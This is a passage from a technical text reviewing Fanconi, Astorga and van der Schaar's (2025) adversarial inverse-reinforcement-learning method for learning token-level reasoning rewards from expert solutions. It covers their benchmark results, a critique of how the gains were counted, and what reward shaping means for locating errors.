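Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted adversarial IRL to written solutions of reasoning problems. They trained a classifier to score each token in its context, and used the log-odds of the classifier's output D, log D − log(1 − D), as the reward. Their method alternates between updating the classifier and training the language model on its own sampled solutions, and never computes a log-sum-exp over possible continuations.

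A classifier trained only to distinguish expert text from model text might learn to recognise writing style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore counted a model's solution as a positive example if its final answer matched the expert's. As negative examples, they used model solutions with a different final answer and expert solutions to which they had added errors.

They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, general science questions and medical reasoning. The learned reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The largest gain they highlight is in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 85.8% with the learned reward. On the science questions, Llama3.1-8B scored lower with the learned reward, at 43.3% compared with 47.2%.

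The count of seven in nine is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of three versions of the reward in each case, judged on the same held-out results. The reward learner also gets a training signal that supervised fine-tuning lacks, because it checks whether a sampled answer matches the expert's. When the expert is reliable, this is close to marking the answer right or wrong. The experiment shows that demonstrations can provide a useful training signal without a separate answer checker, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from IRL itself.

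The learned reward has uses that a fine-tuned policy alone lacks. Fanconi and colleagues used it to choose among 16 sampled solutions, which improved accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. They also used the token scores to find the step where a solution first went wrong, with up to 86.1% accuracy.

The ambiguity of rewards affects these two uses differently. Appending a token works the same way in every text, so the dynamics cannot change as they did for the robot with disabled legs. If the potential is zero at the end of a reply, shaping adds the same amount to the total reward of every reply to a given prompt, which leaves their ranking unchanged. But shaping can move reward between tokens within a reply, so fitting a likelihood to demonstrations cannot identify which token is responsible for an error. In Fanconi and colleagues' token scores, that information must come from another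 source, probably the solutions with inserted errors.

Scoring every token also trained the model poorly in some cases. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4% with a reward on every token, 78.8% when the classifier scored every fifteenth token, and 85.8% when it scored only the last.
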